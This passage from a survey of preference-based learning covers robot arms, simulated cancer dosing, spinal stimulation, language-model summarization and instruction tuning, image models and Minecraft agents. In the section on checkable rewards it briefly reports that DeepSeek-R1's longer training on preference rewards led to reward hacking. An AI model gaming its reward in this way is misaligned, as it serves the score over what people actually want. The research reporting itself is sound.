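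Running the policy takes robot time, and somebody has to define the ranking. *NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) avoids the robot time. For each recorded camera image, the policy proposes several sequences of five actions, and a program ranks them using two measures. The first is how far each sequence is from the demonstrated one. The second uses a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera would see after those actions, and measures how far the prediction is from a goal image. The goal image shows either the end of the task or the moment just after the five demonstrated actions.

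Many vision-language-action models generate movements by *flow matching*, which gradually turns random noise into a sequence of actions. These models don't provide the action probabilities that the loss requires. Hung and colleagues use the network's errors instead, and train the network to reduce its error, relative to the reference network's, more on the preferred actions than on the rejected ones.

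The version of the policy used on the real arm, however, predicts actions as a series of symbols with ordinary probabilities. It first learned from 1,000 demonstrations that people gave by remote control. The table shows how often it succeeded in ten attempts at each of 13 tasks, such as putting an orange on a plate while ignoring a banana.

| How the program ranked the actions | Success |
|---|---|
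| No preference training | 56.9% |
| Distance from the demonstrated actions | 57.7% |
| The same, plus distance from the final image | 61.5% |
| The same, plus distance from the next recorded image | 70.0% |

The best of three rankings raised the number of successful attempts from 74 to 91 out of 130. That is unlikely to be chance alone, but the true gain may be smaller because this was the best result of the three. Ranking by distance from the demonstrated actions added only one success, though on one simulated benchmark it raised the success rate from 77.9 to 81.2 per cent.

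Using a world model can also lead to the wrong behaviour. In a simulated task where the arm had to move one object near another without hitting obstacles, ranking actions only by the predicted final image reduced success from 78.7 to 73.9 per cent. Hung and colleagues suggest that a goal image doesn't show the safety constraints that apply along the way.

The pairs are even simpler in VISTA, a method that Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*. It addresses policies whose actions depend too little on the camera image. When the researchers added noise to the image, the predicted actions changed more in successful attempts than in failed ones.

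VISTA draws lines on a recorded image to show where points in the scene will move next. The preferred actions are those that produced this movement in the demonstration, and the rejected actions come from a different recording in the same training batch. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs teaches the policy to match its actions to the lines, and a further training stage transfers this to images without lines.

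VISTA raised average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, from 76.3 to 79.4 per cent. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, a newer version of the policy completed an average of 4.02 out of five consecutive tasks, up from 3.87. These gains are small, but they required no new demonstrations or robot attempts.

In both NORA-1.5 and VISTA, "preferred" means closer to what a demonstrator did, or to the result. No person compares two good ways of moving the orange. When a program pairs successes with failures, the pairs don't capture individual preferences either, since everybody wants the robot to succeed. These experiments are good evidence that the loss can improve a robot policy, but not that a robot can learn how a particular person likes a task done.

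### Letting people name what they are comparing

When a person compares two attempts, the answer can be hard to interpret. For example, one robot serves toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Choosing the better attempt requires a trade-off. Different people may weigh the two faults differently, and the same person may change their mind between pairs.

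In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators name the qualities they are judging, such as speed, hygiene or careful placing. For each pair of full attempts, the annotators pick a winner on every quality they have named. A single reward network takes a recording and the name of a quality as input, and the researchers train it with a separate Bradley-Terry term for each choice. Because the network starts from a pretrained vision-language model, it can treat "speed" and "fast" as much the same thing.

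The method trains the policy to reproduce every recorded attempt, good or bad, given that attempt's scores on all the selected qualities, rather than using direct preference optimisation. For example, the policy might learn how a robot behaves when its speed score is high and its care score is low, or when both are high. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores. The researchers then run the policy, collect comparisons of its new attempts and train it again.

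The experiments used a real Franka arm on four tasks: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. Across 20 attempts per task, the method outperformed the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points. Policies trained only on success learned to put the plates in the right places but often dropped them.

For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels, or about five answers per pair. Torne and colleagues report that this was about 50 per cent faster per answer than asking for one overall preference, because people watch the videos once and then answer several questions. However, each pair must then take at least two and a half times as long, so the method saves time only if the extra answers are useful.

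A simulation experiment tested whether the extra answers alone explained the advantage of asking about named qualities. When both methods used the same number of answers, policies trained on overall preferences put two objects into containers in 79 per cent of attempts, and policies trained on named qualities did so in 84 per cent. That difference is well within the experimental uncertainty.

Named qualities helped much more when the robot had to combine behaviours from different demonstrations. The demonstrations showed it placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. The policy trained on named qualities learned to place the nut quickly on the right peg, while the policy trained on overall preferences was no faster there than the demonstrations. The policy trained on named qualities could also switch to the left peg, without retraining, when the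 user asked for different scores.

The annotators' criteria changed as the robot improved. In the early rounds of folding shorts, they judged whether each fold happened at all, and later they judged wrinkles and alignment. A list of criteria fixed before the first attempt might have missed these finer distinctions.

### Takeovers as comparisons

People who supervise a robot already express preferences when they grab the controls. The robot was about to do one thing, and they made it do another. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, record each takeover as a comparison in which the human's action beats the one the policy had proposed. The robot also earns 1 point when a classifier detects success, and learns from this by ordinary reinforcement learning. The extra loss is

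g(s) × ( distance from the policy's action to the human's − distance to the rejected action )

The weight g(s) depends on the situation. If the critic network estimates a future reward of 0.8 for the human's action and 0.3 for the policy's current action, the target for the weight is σ(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.62. Once the policy's action is as good as the human's, the target falls to 0.5. With rewards of only 0 or 1, these estimates should lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, which reduces the human's influence without removing it.

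Unlike the other policies in this section, this one started almost random, with a few successful demonstrations in its memory. The table compares it with two methods that also learn from human takeovers. HG-DAgger only imitates the human's actions, while SILRI combines imitation with reinforcement learning. In the final test, all three ran on a real Franka arm without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | SILRI | OHP-RL |
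|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 66% | 68% |

On the sandbag task, SILRI did about as well as OHP-RL when people moved the arm close to the right path. When they only moved it away from danger, success fell to 30 per cent for SILRI and 52 per cent for OHP-RL. SILRI imitates corrections, so it treats a retreat as the correct action, while OHP-RL uses comparisons and treats the retreat only as better than what the robot was about to do, which is closer to what the person meant.

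Without the reinforcement learning objective for the policy, success at pressing the bell fell from 100 to 34 per cent, so takeovers alone were not enough. Mo and colleagues use preferences mostly to make learning safer and faster, while the success signal still defines the task. The person did convey that the robot should approach the bell from above instead of sliding in from the side, which the success signal didn't specify.

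The timing of a takeover may also carry information. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. One set of comparisons ranks each point on the corrected path above the matching point on the robot's planned path. A second ranks each moment before the takeover above the next, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in. A third allows for the behaviour to improve up to an unknown peak before it declines.

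Comparing the corrected and planned paths point by point worked best for inferring where the object should go. The assumption of steady decline worked best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, versus 1.18 seconds for the path comparisons. Using both gave good results on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

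Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a policy on the learned values, so these tests don't show that a robot would behave better. The training for the first test also used the true goals, so its results don't come from preferences alone. The next step would be to train a robot arm with these values and count how often people still need to correct it.

People may also take over from the robot late, either because they looked away until just before a crash or because they trusted the robot and waited to see if it would recover. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) therefore ask the expert afterwards to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash).

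The program assumes that people take over when the robot's accumulated errors exceed their tolerance. If someone with a tolerance of 3 took over in one clip and someone with a tolerance of 1 did not take over in another, the first clip must contain more errors. If the tolerances are reversed, the program can't rank the clips and leaves the pair out.

In a simulated motorway task with human experts, cars trained on takeover comparisons crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs, compared with 83 per cent for the same number of ordinary comparisons and 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. With less accurate information about the delays, the rate for takeover comparisons rose to 58 per cent. Their advantage was smaller at a roundabout and a junction. They also depended on a second training signal, taken from the expert's own driving, without which the car failed in 99 per cent of motorway runs.

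### Success without satisfaction

A policy can complete nearly every task and still fail to do it the way the user wants. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this with *LIBERO-PeRM*, a simulated benchmark that scores task completion and adherence to preferences separately. The preferences cover how the arm moves (avoid the stove), how it carries out a step (hold the mug by its handle) and which objects it chooses (use a coaster to protect the table). The policy receives both the task and the preference in words.

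The strongest policy they tested was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The table shows its results before and after the researchers trained it on demonstrations that followed the preferences. Failed tasks count as zero satisfaction.

| Kind of preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
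| Way of doing a step | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| Choice of object | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

The benchmark gives each attempt a satisfaction score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. For the first two kinds of preference, average satisfaction before training was exactly a quarter of the success rate. This would happen if every successful attempt scored ¼, which would mean the policy never came close to fully satisfying the preference. The success rate was low for preferences about which object to choose because picking the wrong one counts as failing the task.

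Training on demonstrations helped a great deal, but mostly in familiar scenes. When Li and colleagues rearranged the objects, overall satisfaction fell from 82.5 to 28.4 per cent. After learning two preferences separately, a policy satisfied both at once in only a quarter of attempts.

The benchmark covers only preferences that people can put into words and a program can check, and it doesn't test learning from comparisons. An instruction would be the easiest way to convey such preferences, if the robot followed it. Comparisons are more useful for qualities that people recognise but struggle to describe, such as the playfulness of a walk in the study by Clark and colleagues. Still, the results show that a high success rate is no evidence that a robot respects its user's wishes.

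### When a success signal is enough

The main alternative is to learn from the outcomes of attempts, which requires no comparisons. In 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model called π*0.6 with a network that predicts how an attempt will turn out. According to Torne and colleagues, this network learned from whether attempts succeeded and how much time remained until they finished. The policy then learned which recorded actions had done better than expected, so that it could later be prompted to produce actions of that kind.

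This seems the better choice for a factory robot that has to put a part in a box. A sensor can detect success, a clock can measure speed, and it doesn't matter which of two equally quick movements the arm makes. Comparing videos would collect the same information more slowly.

The case for comparisons is stronger when successful attempts differ in quality. A robot can drop a plate with a bang or set it down gently, and both attempts can leave it in the right place. A success signal scores them the same, and a time signal may favour the faster drop. An engineer could count drops as failures, but would have to anticipate this problem and others, such as crooked cutlery and wrinkled shorts.

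Comparisons can also help when complete successes are rare, because a person can still say which of two failures came closer to success. In the simulated container task, the method based on π*0.6 succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the method using named qualities. The labels don't explain all of this difference, because success was only 18 per cent when Torne and colleagues kept the same reward network but averaged its scores and trained the policy with a different algorithm.

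OHP-RL combines the two approaches, using success to define the task and people's choices to influence how the arm completes it. Researchers could test how much the choices add by giving each approach the same amount of human time, since pressing a success button is much quicker than comparing two videos on five qualities.

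## Outside robotics: medical treatment, text, images and open-ended games

Chemotherapy lacks the clear success signal of OHP-RL's bell-pressing task, where preferences were needed only for how the robot arm reached the bell. A higher dose usually shrinks the tumour more but makes the patient sicker, and there is no agreed way to weigh the benefit against the harm.

### A month of simulated chemotherapy

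Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials*, tested reinforcement learning on a simulated cancer trial, and two of the early preference papers borrowed their model. It describes a patient by the tumour's size Y and by the toxicity X, which stands for how ill the treatment has made them. Each month a program chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, and the two numbers change:

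change in Y = 0.15 × max(X, X₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

change in X = 0.1 × max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

X₀ and Y₀ are the values at the start of treatment. Once the tumour's size reaches zero, it stays at zero. The formulas don't describe any particular cancer.

For a patient who starts with a tumour of 1.5 and toxicity of 0.5, a very low and a very high dose lead to these results after one month:

| Dose | Tumour | Toxicity | Sum |
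|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 0.17 | 2.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 2.23 |

In this model the risk of death depends only on the sum. When the sum is 2.23, the risk is about 16 per cent a month, whichever dose the patient received, so the chance of surviving the next month can't show which dose is better. Someone has to decide whether the smaller tumour is worth being so much sicker.

Ordinary reinforcement learning requires that decision to be expressed as a number. Fürnkranz and colleagues count four thresholds and eight scores in the 2009 reward, including the −60 for death. They note that its designers found these values strongly influenced the results.

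### Preference-based policy iteration

Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the reward with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. Under this rule, a course the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient dies in both, the rule does not rank them. If the patient survives both, the better course is the one with lower peak toxicity over the six months or a smaller final tumour, as long as it is no worse on the other measure. If one course has lower peak toxicity and the other leaves a smaller tumour, the rule does not rank them.

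They trained a dosing policy on this rule with an algorithm called *preference-based policy iteration*. It works as follows:

1. The program takes a simulated patient in some state and tries each of four doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) for the current month. The current policy chooses the doses for the remaining months.
2. For every two doses, it simulates ten pairs of treatments and applies the rule to each pair. If one dose wins significantly more often, the program records that this dose is better for a patient in that state.
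3. A classifier learns from these records to rank the four doses for any combination of tumour size and toxicity.
4. The new policy gives each patient the top-ranked dose, and the program repeats the process with it, up to ten times.

The program compares treatment outcomes and counts wins instead of adding up points, so nobody has to decide how many points a death should cost relative to other outcomes. But the method requires a simulator that can return a patient to the same condition and try another dose, which is impossible in a clinic.

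Ranking also makes better use of the simulations. An older algorithm, approximate policy iteration, learns from a state only if one action clearly beats all the others. If two doses are equally good and the other two are clearly worse, it discards all the simulation results for that patient. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured this waste on two standard control problems that have a numeric reward. When the task was to balance a pole using nine possible pushes, the older algorithm could use 27 per cent of the states it had simulated, while the preference-based one could use 78 per cent. For a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, the figures were 15 and 54 per cent. With more actions available, the older algorithm also succeeded less often, whereas the success rate of the preference-based one hardly changed.

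For the cancer task, they trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. They compared it with four policies that always gave the same dose and one that picked doses at random. None of the six was better than another on both average toxicity and average tumour size. But a hospital could also mix constant doses. If it gave half its patients 0.4 every month and the other half 0.7, its averages would lie halfway between those of the two policies. At least one such mixture beat the random policy on both measures, but none beat the learned policy. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate of the six, by a statistically significant margin.

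This is good evidence that a program can learn a sensible treatment policy without assigning a numeric value to death. It is weaker evidence that the method improves on a numeric reward, because the comparison didn't include a policy trained on the 2009 reward or a rule of the kind doctors use, such as lowering the dose when toxicity passes a limit. The learned policy also had to balance tumour size against toxicity, and it produced more toxicity than a constant dose of 0.4 but less than random dosing. No doctor chose that balance, which came from the pairs that the rule could compare and from how the classifier filled in the rest.

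Fürnkranz and colleagues had no human labellers in this test. Akrour and colleagues also had none when they used the same model for APRIL, but they extended the treatment to 12 months, allowed any dose between 0 and 1 and added random noise.

APRIL's simulated expert preferred the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity, which made the task easy. As the table shows, this month's dose doesn't change the sum while there is still a tumour. The sum can fall for good only once the tumour has gone, because a tumour that has gone never returns. The patient in the APRIL experiments starts with a tumour of 1.3 and no toxicity, and three months at the maximum dose remove the tumour. Stopping the drug then brings toxicity back to zero by the eighth month, if we ignore noise and the risk of death. This may be why inverse reinforcement learning, which was given an expert treatment at the start, solved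 the problem by its second round. Akrour and colleagues similarly suggest that tumour and toxicity are both at zero for much of the time under the target behaviour. APRIL needed its 15 rankings to catch up, but CMA-ES, a general-purpose search method, was still far from the target after as many trials.

### Spinal stimulation in patients

Learning from comparisons has been used with real patients mainly in electrical stimulation. Surgeons can implant a strip of electrodes over the lower spinal cord, and the right pattern of pulses, which differs from patient to patient, helps some paralysed people to stand. Each of 16 electrodes can be positive, negative or off, which gives 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations, not counting the choices of frequency and strength.

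Sui, Yue and Burdick (2017), in *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces*, used the CorrDuel algorithm to search these patterns. The patient tried to stand under each pattern, with a frame for balance and a trainer on either side, and clinicians judged which of two attempts was better. Sui and colleagues used comparisons because neither motion capture nor recordings of muscle activity gave a consistent measure of how well someone was standing. They needed specialists to judge the attempts because a good and a mediocre one can look alike to anyone else.

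Like the exoskeleton programs, CorrDuel treats the search as a dueling bandit problem and lets each answer count for similar settings too. Clinical knowledge had cut the list to between 1,000 and 10,000 patterns, but the patients could only do trials in the hundreds, so most patterns would never get a trial of their own. The algorithm therefore computes the electric field that each pattern would produce and takes the correlation r between two fields as their similarity. When pattern i beats pattern j, any other pattern k receives credit for

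(r_ik + r_jk) / (1 + r_ij)

of a comparison. The share of this that counts as a win grows with k's similarity to the winner. Suppose that the two tested patterns have a similarity of 0.5, and that k has a similarity of 0.9 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser. Then k is credited with 0.93 of a comparison and 0.81 of a win, although no patient has tried it. The algorithm keeps a win rate for every pattern, with a margin of error that shrinks as credit builds up, and drops the worst pattern once its range lies entirely below that of the best.

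Sui and colleagues prove that the time needed to find a nearly optimal pattern doesn't depend on how many patterns there are. The proof assumes that every pair of patterns has at least some minimum positive similarity. Some correlations in the clinical data were negative, and the program ignored them, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the patients. In simulations with 2,500 options and 100 comparisons, CorrDuel improved much faster than three algorithms that treated the options as unrelated.

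Two patients took part, and the clinicians made 414 comparisons. Each trial lasted about five minutes, so even if each comparison needed only one new trial, the patients did about 35 hours of standing practice in total. For the patient whose results the paper shows, the algorithm's list of best patterns included every pattern that physicians had picked by hand and some good ones they had missed. Sui and colleagues conclude that CorrDuel did no worse than specialised physicians.

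With two patients, that conclusion is tentative. The study doesn't mention hiding from the judges which patterns came from the algorithm. Both patients could stand with their full weight under the patterns the algorithm found, but earlier patients had done so with settings that clinicians chose by hand, so this isn't evidence for the algorithm. A stronger test would give physicians and the algorithm the same number of hours with each patient and have someone else judge the videos. Two of the three researchers had already applied a related method to standing, using feedback that ranked several settings at a time, in *Clinical Online Recommendation with Subgroup Rank Feedback* (2014).

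*Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* describes how clinicians chose stimulation settings in a clinical trial called E-STAND. They first selected the electrodes by measuring movement and muscle activity, then relied on participants' preferences to set the frequency and length of the pulses. At each of eight follow-up visits, they loaded 15 settings into the stimulator. The participant used one setting for a whole day at home, and that evening reported in an online survey whether it was better or worse than the previous day's.

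A day-long trial can reveal effects that a five-minute trial would miss, such as fatigue. But the participant has to remember the previous day, and the effects of poor sleep can be mistaken for those of a bad setting. Daily trials are also slow, since testing 120 settings would take about four months. Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation*, reported results for five E-STAND participants and used their answers both to estimate each person's preferences and to choose further settings.

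Doctors have also used this kind of tuning to treat pain, which only the patient can feel. *Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization* (2021) reports on one person with chronic pain after a stroke. The patient's pain fell significantly, with no signs of side effects. But the doctors both stimulated two areas of the brain at once and tuned the settings, so we can't tell how much the tuning contributed.

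Trials are much quicker when a sensor can measure the goal. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) tuned spinal stimulation to activate one muscle without the others, a goal that electrodes on the legs can measure. Each trial needed 0.8 seconds of stimulation while the patient sat relaxed in a wheelchair, and an algorithm recommended 441 of the settings tried. This measure can help find settings that control a particular muscle, but it doesn't show whether the patient then stands well.

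### Little clinical work in 2025 and 2026

Recent clinical evidence is limited. *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (2025) comes close to a medical use. A retinal implant produces spots of light whose shape varies from person to person. The researchers first trained a neural network on many simulated users to compute the stimulation for any target image from a few numbers describing the user's vision. Comparisons were then needed only to estimate those numbers. Participants picked the better of two versions of a handwritten digit, each produced with a different guess at the numbers.

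This division of labour is sensible because it leaves the person only a small problem to solve, much as the study by Clark and colleagues used a few numbers to control walking style. But the participants had normal sight and judged simulated images on behalf of an imaginary implant user. A blind person would have to compare real sensations, which the simulation may represent poorly.

*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025), a review of nerve and brain stimulation, compares the patient's task to trying on glasses. It warns that results are hard to reproduce and that a patient's condition and needs change over time. The exoskeleton algorithms also assume fixed preferences, but this weakness matters more for a stimulator, which may stay in the body for years.

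Medicine also raises the question of whose preference counts. In *APRIL* and the spinal study the judge was a doctor, real or simulated, while in E-STAND it was the patient. A patient may accept a larger tumour in exchange for six bearable months, and their doctor may disagree. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026), so far a simulation study, gives the learning program separate labels from patients and providers, which may conflict. For cancer, the review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026) describes reinforcement learning of every kind as less mature than other machine learning. Much of the dosing and scheduling work it cites still uses simulated patients. According to the review, such policies need reliable simulators and safety-focused clinical validation before they can be used on real patients.

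### Summaries and instructions

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary either, but a summary costs almost nothing to produce, and labellers can judge it without putting anyone at risk. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, then used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

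The language model could already write passable summaries, because it had learned from a huge amount of text and then from summaries that people had written. The researchers wanted to improve it without losing that ability, so they subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a post x and a summary y, the model earned

score = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's output, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes this summary, and π_start(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. If β is 0.05 and training has made a summary 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.05 × log 20 = 0.15 points. At 1,000 times as likely, it is 0.35. The model will therefore move away from the starting model only where the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. Averaged over many summaries, the penalty is β times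 the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the term that direct preference optimisation also starts from.

The penalty keeps the model from writing the same few high-scoring phrases for every post. It also keeps the summaries similar to those that people compared, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. PEBBLE and the drone study did not need such a penalty because their robot policies started with random movements, which were not worth preserving.

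People compared the models' summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences 61 per cent of the time, and those from a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries 43 per cent of the time. Longer summaries tend to win such comparisons, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences still won about 65 per cent of the time after the researchers corrected for length. The users' own summaries were often careless, so beating them doesn't mean writing better than a professional editor. The gap between 61 and 43 per cent is more informative, because it shows that the smaller model learned something from comparisons that the larger one hadn't learned by imitation.

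Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from one task to almost any written request in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contains between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so the total lies between 200,000 and 1.2 million. Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with many good examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

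Training on preferences also made the model worse at some standard language tests. The researchers reduced this decline by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, which is another way to preserve the starting model's abilities.

### Preferences alongside checkable rewards

InstructGPT learned almost everything after its initial training from demonstrations and preferences. To train models to do mathematics or write software, developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and the result is the reward. This is the language-model equivalent of the success signal that π*0.6 uses for robots.

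*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) shows a common order of training. The model first imitates good answers, then learns from preferences through direct preference optimisation, and finally trains on problems with checkable answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025), the model instead learned to reason mainly from automatic checks of mathematics and code. The last stage of reinforcement learning used preference-based rewards for general helpfulness only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

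As of 2026, developers still generally train language models with automatic checkers where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and code, and use preferences to shape tone, helpfulness and the quality of open-ended writing. They publish little about the proportions in their newest models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a given model's behaviour comes from each. Many tasks need both, such as programming, where tests can confirm that code runs but not that a colleague will be able to read it.

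### Images

Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on human preferences. The model turns a written description into a picture by gradually removing noise. They used about 850,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset collected through a website where visitors typed in descriptions and chose the better of two pictures.

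The researchers replaced the probabilities in direct preference optimisation with the model's errors at removing noise from the two pictures. NORA-1.5 later used a model's errors in the same way for robot actions.

To judge the result, they generated pictures from a standard set of descriptions with both the original and the retrained model. Five people voted on each pair, and the retrained model won the majority vote 70 per cent of the time. Training only on the preferred pictures made this model worse. Many of those pictures came from weaker models, so they were poor examples to imitate, but the differences between them and the rejected pictures still showed what people liked.

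### What makes text and images easier than robots

The spinal study produced 414 comparisons in at least 35 hours of trials. A computer can generate as many pairs of summaries in minutes, and hundreds of people can label them at once. A labeller can reject a terrible summary without harm, but a bad stimulation pattern can let a patient's legs give way, so two trainers stood beside the patient.

The number of users matters at least as much as the difficulty of collecting a sample. Collecting a million comparisons is practical for a model that millions of people will use. The patient's 200 or so comparisons tune one implant, and most of them will be of little use to the next patient. Methods for exoskeletons and implants therefore have to learn from very few comparisons, while methods for language models can be less efficient.

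Each label is more useful when training starts from a strong pretrained model. In summarization, for example, even the first two summaries a labeller compares are both attempts at the right task. Robot researchers get some of this benefit when they start from a vision-language-action model, but they still have to run the robot to get new attempts.

Chance also affects text generation less than robotics. A word that a language model chooses is always added to the text, so direct preference optimisation can't credit that choice for a lucky result, as it can when a robot happens to keep its grip on a plate.

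### Minecraft tasks judged by people

In Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a landscape made of blocks, attempts are easy to run and harmless, as with text, but each one takes thousands of actions, as with a robot. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) used four Minecraft tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, build a pen for animals in a village, and build a house that suits the village's style. The organisers supplied a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward. To rank the entries, people watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. A rating system similar to the one used in chess turned these choices into scores.

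The competition allowed any kind of human feedback. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning entry. One network learned to move around by imitating the recordings. Another learned to recognise things such as a cave entrance or a good place for a waterfall from images that people had labelled. A hand-written program decided what to do at each stage and carried out the building from fixed instructions. The team did not train the agent on comparisons, although that was an obvious option. The judges also found this agent the most human-like. The runner-up relied on imitation.

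In the 2022 competition, entrants could start from a model that OpenAI had trained on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) review the results in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*. The winning team again combined learned parts with hand-written scripts. The second-placed team's agent searched the recordings for a situation like its current one and copied what the player had done. Human players still did better than any agent.

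Preference learning did not produce the winning entry in either year, even though comparisons decided who won. One likely reason, which also holds back robot arms, is that an agent rarely completes the task early in training, so labellers have no successes to compare. An agent that has learned to wander around and place a few blocks almost never builds a house, while a script builds its first house much sooner. The scripts worked because the four tasks were known in advance and their steps were easy to list. They would be of little help with a different request, such as a treehouse.

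## Who gives the comparisons, what they cost, and when a model can give them

The Minecraft judges watched videos of whole attempts before choosing, while the Atari contractors needed a few seconds per pair. Each choice counts as one label, so the number of labels is a poor measure of how much human work a method requires.

### What a comparison costs

A fuller measure of human effort is

total time = number of labels × (time to watch + time to decide) + time spent waiting for new clips

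The time needed to collect preferences varies widely between applications. Each answer takes 3 to 5 seconds for the Atari clips, while a single trial with a spinal stimulator takes five minutes. With DAPPER, most of the time is spent waiting for new policies to train.

Response time also doesn't show how hard the choice is, since someone who sees no difference may guess quickly. The share of "can't tell" answers is a better measure.

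Even the number of comparisons depends on how they are counted. *ICPL*, the method used to train a humanoid to jump, uses 49. In each of five rounds, the person picks the best of six videos, counted as five comparisons, and then the worst of the remaining five, counted as four. Choosing the overall winner from the five rounds adds four more, so the total is 5 × 9 + 4 = 49. The person watches 30 different videos, each showing a fully trained robot, and the experiment takes up to a day. At the contractors' speed, 49 comparisons of short clips would take about four minutes at most.

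Few studies have had people teach the same task with different kinds of feedback. Bıyık reports that his group's method for learning from spoken-style comments, such as a request to cut larger slices, was almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons. The user watches one trajectory instead of two, and their choice of what to comment on also shows what they care about. A system can also learn more from a takeover than from an ordinary comparison, as in the motorway study by Zhu and colleagues, but only someone able to drive the car could take over.

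### Live scores turned into comparisons

A person can also score a robot continuously while it learns, without stopping to answer questions. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people scoring an agent this way in three simulated games: bowling, a treasure hunt, and hide and seek. They gave scores between −1 and 1 for five minutes in bowling and ten in the other games. The agent learned from these scores and from a reward for completing the task. It then trained for another 15 to 50 minutes with a reward model in place of the person.

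An earlier method, GUIDE, trained that model to predict the scores themselves. But Ji and Chen found that nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times. They suspect that people's standards rise, so that viewers who are at first pleased to see the agent explore later expect it to reach the goal.

Suppose a viewer scores wandering 0.6 and standing still 0.2 in the second minute, then −0.1 and −0.5 in the eighth. A model that predicts scores has to fit a later score for wandering that is lower than the earlier score for standing still. If we compare only scores given at about the same time, wandering ranks higher both times, so the comparisons agree.

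Pref-GUIDE converts scores into comparisons using five-second windows of ten consecutive scores. It compares every pair of scores in a window, which gives 45 comparisons, and records a tie if two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the range. These 45 labels add no information to the ten scores, but they leave out the overall level, which seems to be the least reliable part.

In Ji and Chen's study, reward models fitted to comparisons from the 15 people with the best results on cognitive tests trained significantly better agents than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 people included, the new method did slightly worse than GUIDE on the treasure hunt. A second version takes a vote among all 50 people's reward models on each pair and uses the share of votes as the label. This version performed best in both groups. On the treasure hunt and hide and seek, it also beat a reward that experts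 had written from distances and the area explored.

Removing either the five-second window or the tie rule made the agents worse, which supports the idea that distant scores aren't comparable. However, nobody in the study compared two clips, so the study doesn't show that people find comparisons easier. The inconsistent scores could also come from inattention or slow reactions. Slow reactions would cause errors even within a window, because a viewer who responds one second late scores behaviour two places further along.

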